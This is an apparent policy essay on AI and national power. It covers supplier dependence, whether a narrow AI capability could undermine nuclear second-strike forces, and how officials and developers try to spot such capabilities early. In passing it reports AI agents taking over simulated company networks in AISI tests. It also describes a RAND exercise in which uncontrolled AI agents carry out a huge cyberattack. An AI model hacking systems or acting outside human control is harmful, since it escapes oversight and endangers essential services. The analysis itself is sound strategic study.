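A lead in driverless taxis could be very valuable to Alphabet and still do little for the United States against China, and a lead in customer service would do even less. Governments gain most when a useful ability spreads through their economies, whereas a company profits from keeping it rare. In *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, Kerry and Mishra (2026) advise countries to apply AI to industries they are already good at. Bangladesh, for instance, could use computer vision to check the quality of its garments. It would not need to own the model, and it would lose nothing if the developer sold the same model to many other customers.

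Software copying saves money for countries that import most of their software and reduces income for countries that export it. It could also weaken sanctions. In 2025 the US government briefly restricted sales of chip-design software to China, which worked as a threat because Chinese firms had few good substitutes. A rough copy would not replace such software, since a small error can ruin a very expensive chip, but a rough copy that keeps improving may be enough for ordinary engineering design.

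A state can also come to depend on a company within its own borders. In Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic, the danger can come from supply concentrated in one organisation as well as in one country. The Pentagon discovered this in its contract dispute with Anthropic. It now has eight approved AI suppliers for its most secret networks instead of one, but extra suppliers protect a ministry only if their models can do the same job. If only one company's restricted model can find a certain class of flaw in the ministry's networks, the other suppliers cannot replace it.

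A ministry that relies on Claude also relies indirectly on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computers, and on investors to keep funding a company whose commitments are eleven times its annualised revenue. If such a company ran short of money, a government that could not do without its model might have to rescue it.

No supplier can withdraw an open-weight model that runs on a ministry's own computers. Being a few months behind the best models hardly matters for translating documents, but it could matter a great deal for defending a network against an intruder who has the newest model.

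## Could one narrow capability be decisive?

One outstanding ability could let a state do a rival great harm without coming close to dominating it. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires that the holder be able to keep that position indefinitely. This is much harder to achieve than winning a war. Drones helped Azerbaijan win its 2020 war against Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh, but they gave it no power over Russia.

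The argument that a single capability could clear the bar has four premises:

1. One side gains a large lead in one capability.
2. It puts the capability to use before its rivals copy it.
3. The rivals have no cheap countermeasure.
4. The capability takes away the rivals' means of retaliation.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all four were true would be 24%.

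### The case for a decisive capability

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers in a decisive advantage expect one to arise. AI takes over AI research, and a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader's AI then designs new weapons and helps to produce them in huge numbers. Finally, the leader uses the weapons, or threatens to use them, to shut down everyone else's AI programmes. The sequence depends on the feedback loop in AI research speeding up instead of fading.

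RAND's Jim Mitre gave the US Senate a narrower example in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He warned that advanced AI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on an enemy's computers so thorough that the enemy could not strike back with a cyberattack of its own. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers from the top 1% of the profession.

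He adapted the phrase from nuclear strategy, in which a "splendid first strike" destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. In his version, the victim loses only its ability to retaliate by hacking. A nuclear-armed victim would still have its missiles, so even a perfect strike of this kind would not satisfy the fourth premise.

Hendrycks and colleagues write about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They think it could give one state superweapons, including sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and systems that find mobile missile launchers. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", an overwhelming advantage short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly". They compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

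That argument concerns very broad AI. A narrow capability could have the same effect only if it defeated nuclear retaliation by itself or, like AI research, produced other capabilities that did. Nuclear forces are therefore the hardest test for the four premises.

### How submarines and mobile missiles hide

A second-strike force is the nuclear weapons a state expects to still have after an attack and can use to retaliate. Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that such forces are hard to eliminate because nuclear weapons are small enough to hide and so destructive that an attacker has to find nearly all of them.

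Britain puts all its nuclear weapons on submarines. The United States also has bombers and missiles in underground silos. Russia and China have missiles on large trucks as well.

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Only low-frequency sound travels far under water, and the ocean distorts it. Shipping adds more noise every year, and designers have made submarines' propellers, hulls and machinery steadily quieter. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

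A truck is easier to see but also moves faster. Its crew can wait under netting or in a tunnel, then drive a short distance at night or under cloud. An attacker who loses sight of it has to bombard everywhere it could have reached by the time the warheads land:

**area to attack = π × (speed of the launcher × time since it was last seen)²**

Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A truck-mounted launcher moving at 40 km an hour could drive up to 20 km in any direction in that time, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Assuming one warhead disables any launcher within 4 km, the attacker needs at least 25 warheads for a single launcher. A missile fired from a nearby submarine on a low path might arrive in ten minutes. The area would then shrink to 140 square kilometres, and three or four warheads might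 be enough. Doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple the area. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker.

### What better sensors and AI add

Nuclear forces were becoming easier to destroy before the recent advances in AI. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accurate missiles and better sensors were undermining the two main ways of protecting these forces, hardening and hiding. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.

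The change is clearest for silos. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of the 2017 article, a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If an attacker fired one warhead at each of 200 silos, on average 182 would have survived in 1985 and 20 in 2017. With three warheads per silo at the 2017 accuracy, and assuming misses are independent, the attacker would have an 82% chance of destroying all 200. However, the defender could launch its missiles as soon as its radars and satellites detected the attack.

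Hidden weapons are harder to target, and AI's ability to search images and signals matters most for finding them. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training a recognition system. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes secret US research into using AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic detectors to find submarines, but physics limits how much software can improve detection. The magnetic disturbance from a steel hull weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector must be a thousand times as sensitive to work at ten times the range. It would take about 3.2 million detectors, each with a range of 1 km, to cover 10 million square kilometres, which is less than 3% of the world's ocean. Software that doubled their sensitivity would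 extend their range by only 26%, and covering the same area would still take about 2 million.

Satellites could cover the ocean with far fewer sensors. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes large fleets of satellites equipped with radar and lasers. The radar would spot the wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface, and the lasers would find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. He acknowledges that wakes are visible only in certain conditions and that the lasers need clear weather. A submarine can also slow down, dive deeper or stay under cloud.

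Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires.

The tenfold rate is a demanding assumption, since AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work, including trials at sea. Even with a century's worth of research, a navy would still have to build and deploy the sensors, and some of the same research would make submarines quieter. The example is more useful as a warning about planning, because a navy that learns in 2040 that its new submarines are easy to find cannot replace them before the 2050s.

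### What the hiding side can do

The best-known sceptics are Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. They made their case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and at length in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. They accept that AI will make missile launchers and submarines easier to track, but they expect the countries being tracked to respond, often cheaply. Those countries can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks, jam sensors and play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. In a crisis, they could also shoot down satellites.

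In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald modelled a search that combined several sensors, including radar satellites. He found that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep mobile missiles safe today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. Lieber told Inside Science that North Korea would have countermeasures to whatever technology the United States developed.

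Some countermeasures work no matter how intelligent the opponent is. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private. No AI can predict the result without information about the toss. A missile launcher crew could choose its next hiding place the same way, and a searcher would have to see the truck move to know where it went.

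The Cold War partly supports both sides. Lieber and Press note that at times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy had a large lead in one narrow capability, and the Soviet Union was slow to respond. Yet the lead was not decisive, because the Soviet Union also had missiles and bombers on land.

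The hiding side gets more warning when the searcher has to build new hardware. Rivals can see thousands of new satellites or a chain of underwater sensors, and they have years to respond. But if the searcher gets better at analysing data it already collects, rivals may not notice. Winter-Levy considers this the more likely way for a dangerous window to open. The searcher might have this capability to itself for only a few months, but it could use it almost at once. Such a window would probably be more dangerous for trucks than for submarines, because satellites already photograph trucks, while analysis can't recover a submarine's sound if no microphone picked it up.

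### Finding every launcher

The attacker's main difficulty is that it has to succeed against every weapon at the same time. If it locates each hidden launcher with probability p, and each search succeeds or fails independently of the others, then for n launchers:

**chance of locating all of them = pⁿ**

| Chance of locating each launcher | All 4 | All 10 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 0.5% |
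| 99% | 96% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of finding any given launcher has a fair chance of finding all of them in a force of 4, but almost no chance in a force of 50. To have a 90% chance of finding all 50, it would need a 99.8% chance of finding each one. It would also have to destroy the launchers before they moved or fired, which lowers every figure in the table.

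The survival of a nuclear force depends on how many launchers are in hiding, which may be far fewer than the country owns. Britain has four missile submarines but often has only one on patrol, while the others are in port or in dock. An attacker with a 90% chance of finding that one submarine would have a 90% chance of finding Britain's whole hidden force. Small arsenals are therefore much more vulnerable than large ones to a sudden improvement in sensing. Lieber and Press conclude that the strongest countries should still be able to protect their weapons, while weaker ones will struggle.

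The results change greatly if the searches tend to succeed or fail together. This is likely, because one AI system would probably be looking for all the launchers. A decoy that fooled it once could fool it everywhere, and a method that worked on one truck would probably work on others of the same type. In the next table, the average chance of locating each launcher is still 90%.

| How the 50 searches are related | Chance of locating all 50 | When the attacker misses some |
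|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | It usually misses about 5 |
| Partly linked: 99% each if the method works, 9% if the enemy has defeated it | 54% | One time in ten, it misses about 45 |
| Fully linked: the method finds all or none | 90% | One time in ten, it misses all 50 |

In the last two rows, the method has a 90% chance of working. Linked failures make complete success much more likely, so the 0.5% is not reassuring. They also make the worst result far worse, because in the fully linked case the attacker has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war against an untouched enemy.

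An attacker could partly test its method in peacetime by following launchers for months and checking the results against other sources, as the US Navy could with Soviet submarines. But it couldn't test whether the enemy has a deception in reserve for wartime, or whether hundreds of simultaneous strikes would all go to plan. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate an operation's odds of success when it involves thousands of uncertain steps and can't be rehearsed.

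Having several kinds of weapon protects a defender from losing them all to a single cause. If an attacker needs separate methods to find submarines, find trucks and catch bombers on the ground, and each has a 90% chance of complete success, the chance that all three succeed is only 73%.

### Combining a strike with a shield

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect strike. Suppose each of the 50 launchers carries one missile, the attacker destroys each launcher with probability p, and its defences stop each surviving missile with probability m. Then, if the events are independent:

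**chance that no missile gets through = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − m))⁵⁰**

A strike with a 90% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers has a 0.5% chance of destroying them all. A shield with an 80% chance of stopping each missile has almost no chance of stopping all 50. Used together, they have a 36% chance of preventing every missile from getting through, or 90% if the strike has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. The nearest thing to a decisive advantage would therefore be a combination of several good capabilities, which is a reason to fear AI that improves many capabilities at once more than AI that improves only one.

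Pimpale's argument depends on such a combination. An attacker would have to delay the enemy's launch, find submarines and trucks, destroy silos, intercept the remaining missiles and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks cost has been the main obstacle. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building a huge missile shield would make sense.

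Pimpale's own figures suggest a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research accounts for 28 to 48% of spending and administration for 21 to 22%. The remaining 31 to 51% goes to production, including materials and technicians. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale expects some of that cut because components are expensive to design and test. But that expense matters most in small production runs, and his shield needs tens of thousands of interceptors.

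The rival's costs would also have to stay the same, but a country whose AI was half a year behind could cut its own costs nearly as much. Missiles can carry decoys, which are usually much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says one proposed US shield might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

A state that lost confidence in its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

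### Cutting off the order to launch

An attacker could try to block the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. Winter-Levy considers hacking the command systems that carry this order the most plausible route for AI, but also the most uncertain. AI agents have already taken over AISI's hardest simulated company network, but that network was small and had no human defenders. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 separate systems, some with no connection to outside networks.

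An intruder cannot test its software on the real target without risking discovery, and a state that discovered the intrusion might think a nuclear attack had begun. Even if the software worked, it might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system designed to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

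Hacking would be more useful for gaining time. If it delayed an enemy's response by half an hour, the attacker's missiles could reach the enemy's silos before the enemy launched from them. Hacking would again be one part of a larger attack.

### How much retaliation is enough?

The fourth premise may hold even if the attacker can't destroy every weapon. Suppose an enemy has 300 warheads and the attacker can destroy 295. Most academic specialists think the remaining five would still deter any sane leader, since each could destroy much of a city. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, a country that could greatly reduce its losses might also make its threats more believable.

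How much damage a leader would accept depends on what is at stake and who is in charge, so it can't be settled by calculation. AI could therefore matter even without making a perfect strike possible, because a rival that expected to lose 98% of its weapons might back down in a crisis over something it cared about only moderately.

A nuclear-armed rival would be much less likely to give way over its survival than over a lesser issue. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat the stronger one. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth, yet have little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes. This is a serious problem for the idea of subnuclear dominance, because even a state that led in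 hacking, drones and economic growth would have to stop short of anything for which a nuclear rival would risk war.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years, the United States had the atomic bomb and no other country could build one. CNAS's *We Need Mutually Assured Destruction* (2017) dates the nuclear standoff between Washington and Moscow from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Until then, the first premise held and the second partly held.

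The atomic bomb helped to end the war against Japan, which was already close to defeat and could not retaliate in kind. It was much less effective against the Soviet Union. While only the United States had the bomb, communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. In 1948 President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

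One reason was that the United States had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948. This is a case of adoption lag, since the country had the capability long before it had an arsenal. Another reason was that the Soviet army could have retaliated by overrunning much of Western Europe, so the fourth premise failed even though the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor, and doubted that the public would tolerate it.

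The United States also overestimated how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953. The Soviets tested their first in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American programme. A state or company that leads in AI and keeps its best systems secret could also overestimate how long its lead will last.

The comparison has limits. An AI capability that runs on existing computers could spread through a military faster than the United States could build atomic bombs in 1946, and a government less cautious than Truman's might have used the monopoly differently. Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, was among those who argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons, because he feared what would happen once both sides had the bomb.

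### Why belief alone can lead to an attack

Russell wanted the leading state to act before its advantage ran out. A state that is falling behind can have a similar reason to act before its rival's advantage arrives. It need not be right about the technology. Let b be its leaders' estimate of the chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, L the loss they would expect if it did, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C the cost of attacking. An attack looks worthwhile when:

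**b × s × L > C**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 units if a rival gained a decisive advantage (L = 100). An open war with an expected loss of 40 and a 50% chance of preventing that advantage looks worthwhile only if leaders think the advantage is more than 80% likely. Secret sabotage with an expected loss of 2 and a 20% chance of success looks worthwhile above 10%. The example shows why rivals are more likely to try sabotage than war, and why exaggerated claims about AI are dangerous. If an official doubles the leaders' estimate of that likelihood (b) by repeating a company's boasts, the effect on their decision is the same as if a real breakthrough had doubled it.

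Council on Foreign Relations material on nuclear proliferation says the period just before a country acquires nuclear weapons is the most dangerous, and cites the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. The danger may last longer with AI, because no test explosion marks when a country crosses the threshold. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that this kind of long uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Openness seems the more valuable half of Kreps's proposal, because it reduces mistaken fears without requiring anyone to hurry.

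Fear could also hold leaders back. Winter-Levy notes that they know what a nuclear war would look like but have little idea what losing an AI race would mean. Many would hesitate to risk nuclear war to avoid a loss whose consequences are unclear. They might instead build more warheads, let junior officers order a launch or plan to fire on the first warning, each of which makes an accidental war more likely.

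### Sabotage, restraint and riding it out

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the temptation to attack as a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state would have less reason to make an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. But outsiders can hardly tell when a project has gone too far, and a mistaken attack could start the war it was meant to prevent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats.

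Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A public promise would be easy to make, and an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it was strong enough. Leaders and their aims also change. But rivals need not be completely convinced. In the example above, a promise that lowered b from 12% to 8% would make sabotage look pointless.

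RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) offer a plan that depends less on trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack can retaliate afterwards, so its owner does not have to fire at the first alarm. Similarly, a country confident it could survive a period of being behind might find artificial general intelligence (AGI) less frightening. A rival's breakthrough would then threaten a smaller loss (L in the formula). Tougher data centres would also lower s for anyone considering an attack on them.

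Frelinger and Mueller's plan is easier to adopt than a treaty because it does not aim to win the race or slow it down. It also fits the evidence on nuclear forces, where the defender often has cheaper options than the attacker. Its weakness is that some countermeasures would have to be started before anyone knew whether the threat was real. An army can build dummy trucks in weeks, but a navy needs a decade or more to design and build a new class of submarine.

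## Identifying the important capabilities in advance

Governments and AI developers try to identify important capabilities early because responding to them can take years. A navy that needs a decade to replace its submarines, for example, cannot wait until a rival has learned to find them. Governments and developers draw up official lists, set thresholds, look for early milestones, interview experts and rehearse crises. Some of the older attempts can now be checked against what has happened since.

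### Official lists

A critical-technology list covers the fields that a government considers vital to its security or economy. Officials use such lists to direct research money, screen foreign investment and restrict exports. The entries are often very broad. In November 2025 the Pentagon cut its list from 14 areas to six, one of which is applied artificial intelligence. That entry doesn't indicate whether AI for hacking is a greater concern than AI for sonar.

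The United States produced dozens of lists of critical technologies in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Japan seemed about to overtake it in technology. A national panel of 13 people made its choices without stating any criteria. Ding and Dafoe checked the American choices against their own test and found that some technologies were wrongly included and others wrongly left out.

Some apparent weaknesses received attention they did not deserve. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, which led to new councils and commissions. The department's method counted everything those industries sold, including scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead, the balance for 1985 to 1988 changed from a $17 billion deficit to a $3.5 billion surplus.

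Also in 1986, the government declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated five-year limits on exports from Japan and other countries. Many of the tools were standard models made in several countries, and Japan dominated American imports only in certain specialised tools, such as grinders for ceramics. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that had been making America less dependent on Japan.

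Other things escaped notice, such as rayon, which a committee looking for advanced technology was unlikely to think of. In November 1988 Avtex, the only maker of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. Approving a substitute would have taken longer than the remaining stock would last, so officials had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open.

Even correctly identifying an important technology could achieve little. The Pentagon listed software as an important technology in 1990. By then its weapons programmes had used about 400 programming languages and variants, but the office promoting a common language never had a budget above $7 million, and the air force sent nobody to a meeting on common standards.

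Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that the case cannot prove their theory, because they use the theory to decide what counts as a mistake. They add that Japan's later economic troubles removed the long-term danger in machine tools anyway. The trade figures and the Avtex scare were still failures by almost any standard, and both came from looking at whole industries instead of particular products and suppliers.

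### An export control on one narrow ability

In January 2020 the US government instead singled out one narrow AI capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), a Commerce Department rule, required a licence to export certain image-analysis software to any country except Canada. The department could use the same procedure to control exports of anything that might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage.

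The rule applied only to software that let a user mark objects, such as vehicles, in images taken from above, and then trained a neural network on the marked examples to find similar objects. The software also had to adjust the examples for scale, colour and rotation. The rule would not have covered a program that lacked a screen for marking objects, or a general-purpose model that already recognised vehicles. It also did not cover labelled images, which a rival would find harder to obtain than the methods.

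The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier used the same procedure for an epoxy that hides components from X-rays. A material is much easier to define than an ability that many different programs can provide.

The control was also meant to be temporary. It lasted a year and could be extended twice, by a year each time, if the United States asked the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, to adopt it too. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) then extended the control to January 2023. Two years after the United States imposed the control, the group had still not properly discussed the proposal, and foreign competitors remained free to sell similar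 software.

### Developers' thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government must act. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. The risk from a capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

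Google DeepMind identifies ways a model could help cause severe harm, then asks how capable the model would have to be to do so. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but promised only to investigate models' hacking abilities. Eighteen months later, its Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company.

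The companies disagree about persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025 and now addresses it through its usage rules, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September to the capabilities for which it sets thresholds. Experiments give each side some support. A chatbot can shift the opinions of people who are paid to argue with it, but has had little success when it raises politics unasked.

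OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the cybersecurity skills of its Astra models is the most important use of a threshold so far. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. Astra failed on Irregular's hardest challenges, so the rating doesn't mean that it can break into anything.

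The rating describes models that already exist, so it isn't a forecast, but it can still give everyone else some advance warning. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, a hospital has about that long before attackers can download a similarly capable model.

Developers also tend to set thresholds for abilities they can test on their own computers. None of the three companies has a threshold for finding submarines, which depends on sensors and recordings that the companies don't have. Because the thresholds are meant to prevent disasters, they can also miss an ability that mainly gives one army an advantage over another. The Maven targeting system, for example, would probably not have triggered any of them.

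### Milestones that give early warning

*Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes a way to identify early warning signs of important developments in AI. It calls these signs canaries, after the birds coal miners carried because they reacted to poisonous gas before people did. Experts agree on a future development that would matter and list the milestones that might lead to it. They then draw a diagram with arrows showing which milestones make others possible. A milestone with many arrows leading out of it is a good canary, because reaching it could make several abilities possible at once.

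The value of a canary depends on how long people need to react:

**useful warning = time from milestone to capability − time needed to respond**

Hacking is an example, though only in hindsight. Models began solving AISI's expert-level puzzles in about April 2025. A model first took over AISI's small simulated network 12 months after that, and AISI reported the defeat of its hardened network after 20 months. Starting in April 2025, a company that needed six months to speed up its patching would have finished six months before the first takeover, but a government that needed ten years to replace its equipment would have been far too late.

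A canary can also raise a false alarm. In 2018 Dafoe gave Winograd schemas as an example of simple common-sense questions that AI could not answer. One such question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Many researchers expected that a machine would need real common sense to answer these questions. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% right, yet they still made elementary mistakes on other tasks.

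The opposite failure, a capability that arrives without much warning, is likely when it needs several ingredients. Dafoe illustrates this with a simple function:

**progress = the smallest of X, Y and Z**

Suppose that in submarine detection X is sensors, Y is recordings and Z is software, each scored from 0 to 1. If the recordings and software are ready (Y = Z = 1) but there are no sensors (X = 0), progress is zero. It jumps to 1 once the sensors arrive. An analyst who watched only the software would have seen no change for years. The best early warning may therefore be a rival's orders for underwater sensors, even if its AI is not visibly improving.

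### Interviews and rehearsals

For their 2026 paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 named experts, most of whom had held senior posts in the US government or its weapons laboratories. The paper lists 12 open technical questions, such as whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost no outward sign. None of the experts was confident they could predict the future. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said leaders hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

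Interviews are a good way to learn which changes would upset existing plans, since the interviewees made many of those plans, but a poor way to learn which changes are likely. The interviewees also included Horowitz and the president of RAND, whose work already shapes the field, so agreement with other studies may be weaker evidence than it looks.

The paper also suggests that governments could track how quickly a country can produce AI output of a given quality, and how long it would take to redirect its computers to national purposes in an emergency. Together, these measures would show how heavily a rival could use a capability, though neither identifies a particular one.

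RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises assume that governments will probably make much of their AI policy in response to crises. In each exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior US officials who must advise the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a huge cyberattack turns out to have been carried out by AI agents that no one controls. The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They concluded that the government would need quick ways to analyse an unfamiliar AI, backup systems for essential services and a plan written beforehand.

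In another scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has built AGI first and asks for government help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report on six runs, found that players had to judge whether such technical claims were true. They also wanted a quick way to tell whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would were more willing to take aggressive steps.

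The exercises can't show which capability will come first, because their designers choose it. They are better at showing what a government would be unable to do. Both scenarios revealed a shortage of people in government who can examine an AI and say what it can do. Having more of these people would help no matter which capability arrived.

### How two old lists have held up

Bostrom's 2014 list and Dafoe's 2018 lists are old enough to check against later developments. Besides the entries described earlier, Dafoe's agenda mentions command and control, air combat and undersea combat. In the table, "strategic scale" means a state or company has used the ability widely enough to change what it can do relative to rivals. "In tests" covers experiments, simulations and limited use. "Not shown" means there is no good public evidence.

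| Ability | Listed by | Status, December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Both | Strategic scale | States and criminals use it, and governments are paying for new defences |
| Improving AI itself | Both | Strategic scale | Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before |
| Economic productivity | Bostrom | Strategic scale | Customers pay for it on a huge scale |
| Image and signal analysis, command and control | Dafoe | Strategic scale | US forces used Maven throughout the Iran campaign |
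| Surveillance | Dafoe | Strategic scale | Facial recognition appears to reduce protest in China |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Both | In tests | Strong effects in paid conversations, weak ones elsewhere |
| Strategy and bargaining | Both | In tests | Skilled play in a board game |
| Science and engineering | Both | In tests | Working proteins and the attack on HAWK, but no new weapon |
| Profiling and mapping social networks | Dafoe | In tests | Models can link anonymous accounts |
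| Autonomous weapons | Dafoe | In tests | Drones guide themselves, but people pick the targets |
| Air combat | Dafoe | In tests | Dogfights with safety pilots on board |
| Finance | Dafoe | In tests | Good forecasts, but no public proof of a lasting edge in markets |
| Lie detection | Dafoe | Not shown | Little better than chance |
| Manufacturing | Dafoe | Not shown | No large gain on public record |
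| Undersea combat | Dafoe | Not shown | No public results |

Three of Bostrom's six tasks have reached strategic scale, compared with four of the 14 rows that include Dafoe's entries. Bostrom's list looks better mainly because its entries are broader. "Economic productivity" was almost certain to succeed if AI was useful at all, whereas "lie detection" was a more specific prediction and failed. None of the six tasks meets Bostrom's own, much stricter standard for a superpower.

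Some of the ratings are debatable. Readers who count any self-guiding drone as an autonomous weapon would raise the rating for autonomous weapons to strategic scale, and those who doubt the Chinese protest data would rate surveillance lower.

The table omits any capability that both lists left out, because every row comes from one of them. The clearest omission is mathematics, which neither list names separately. AI has since made some of its most dramatic progress in mathematics, and many codes depend on it.

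Lie detection is the most instructive of the forecasts that proved wrong. Dafoe listed it first among the abilities a leading laboratory might suddenly achieve, and included it among the technologies that could make a totalitarian government very hard to remove. Surveillance became useful to such governments without lie detection. Even in 2018, asking about training data would have distinguished the two abilities, because data is plentiful for faces and scarce for real lies.

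Neither author ranked the abilities by likelihood or gave dates, which was reasonable for research but makes the lists hard to use. A defence ministry that followed Dafoe's list in 2018 would have had to split its money among more than a dozen areas, most of which have not yet reached strategic scale.

### Nearly everyone expected too little

Forecasters give dates, so their record is easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that if leaders said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

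Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, and several were still too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |

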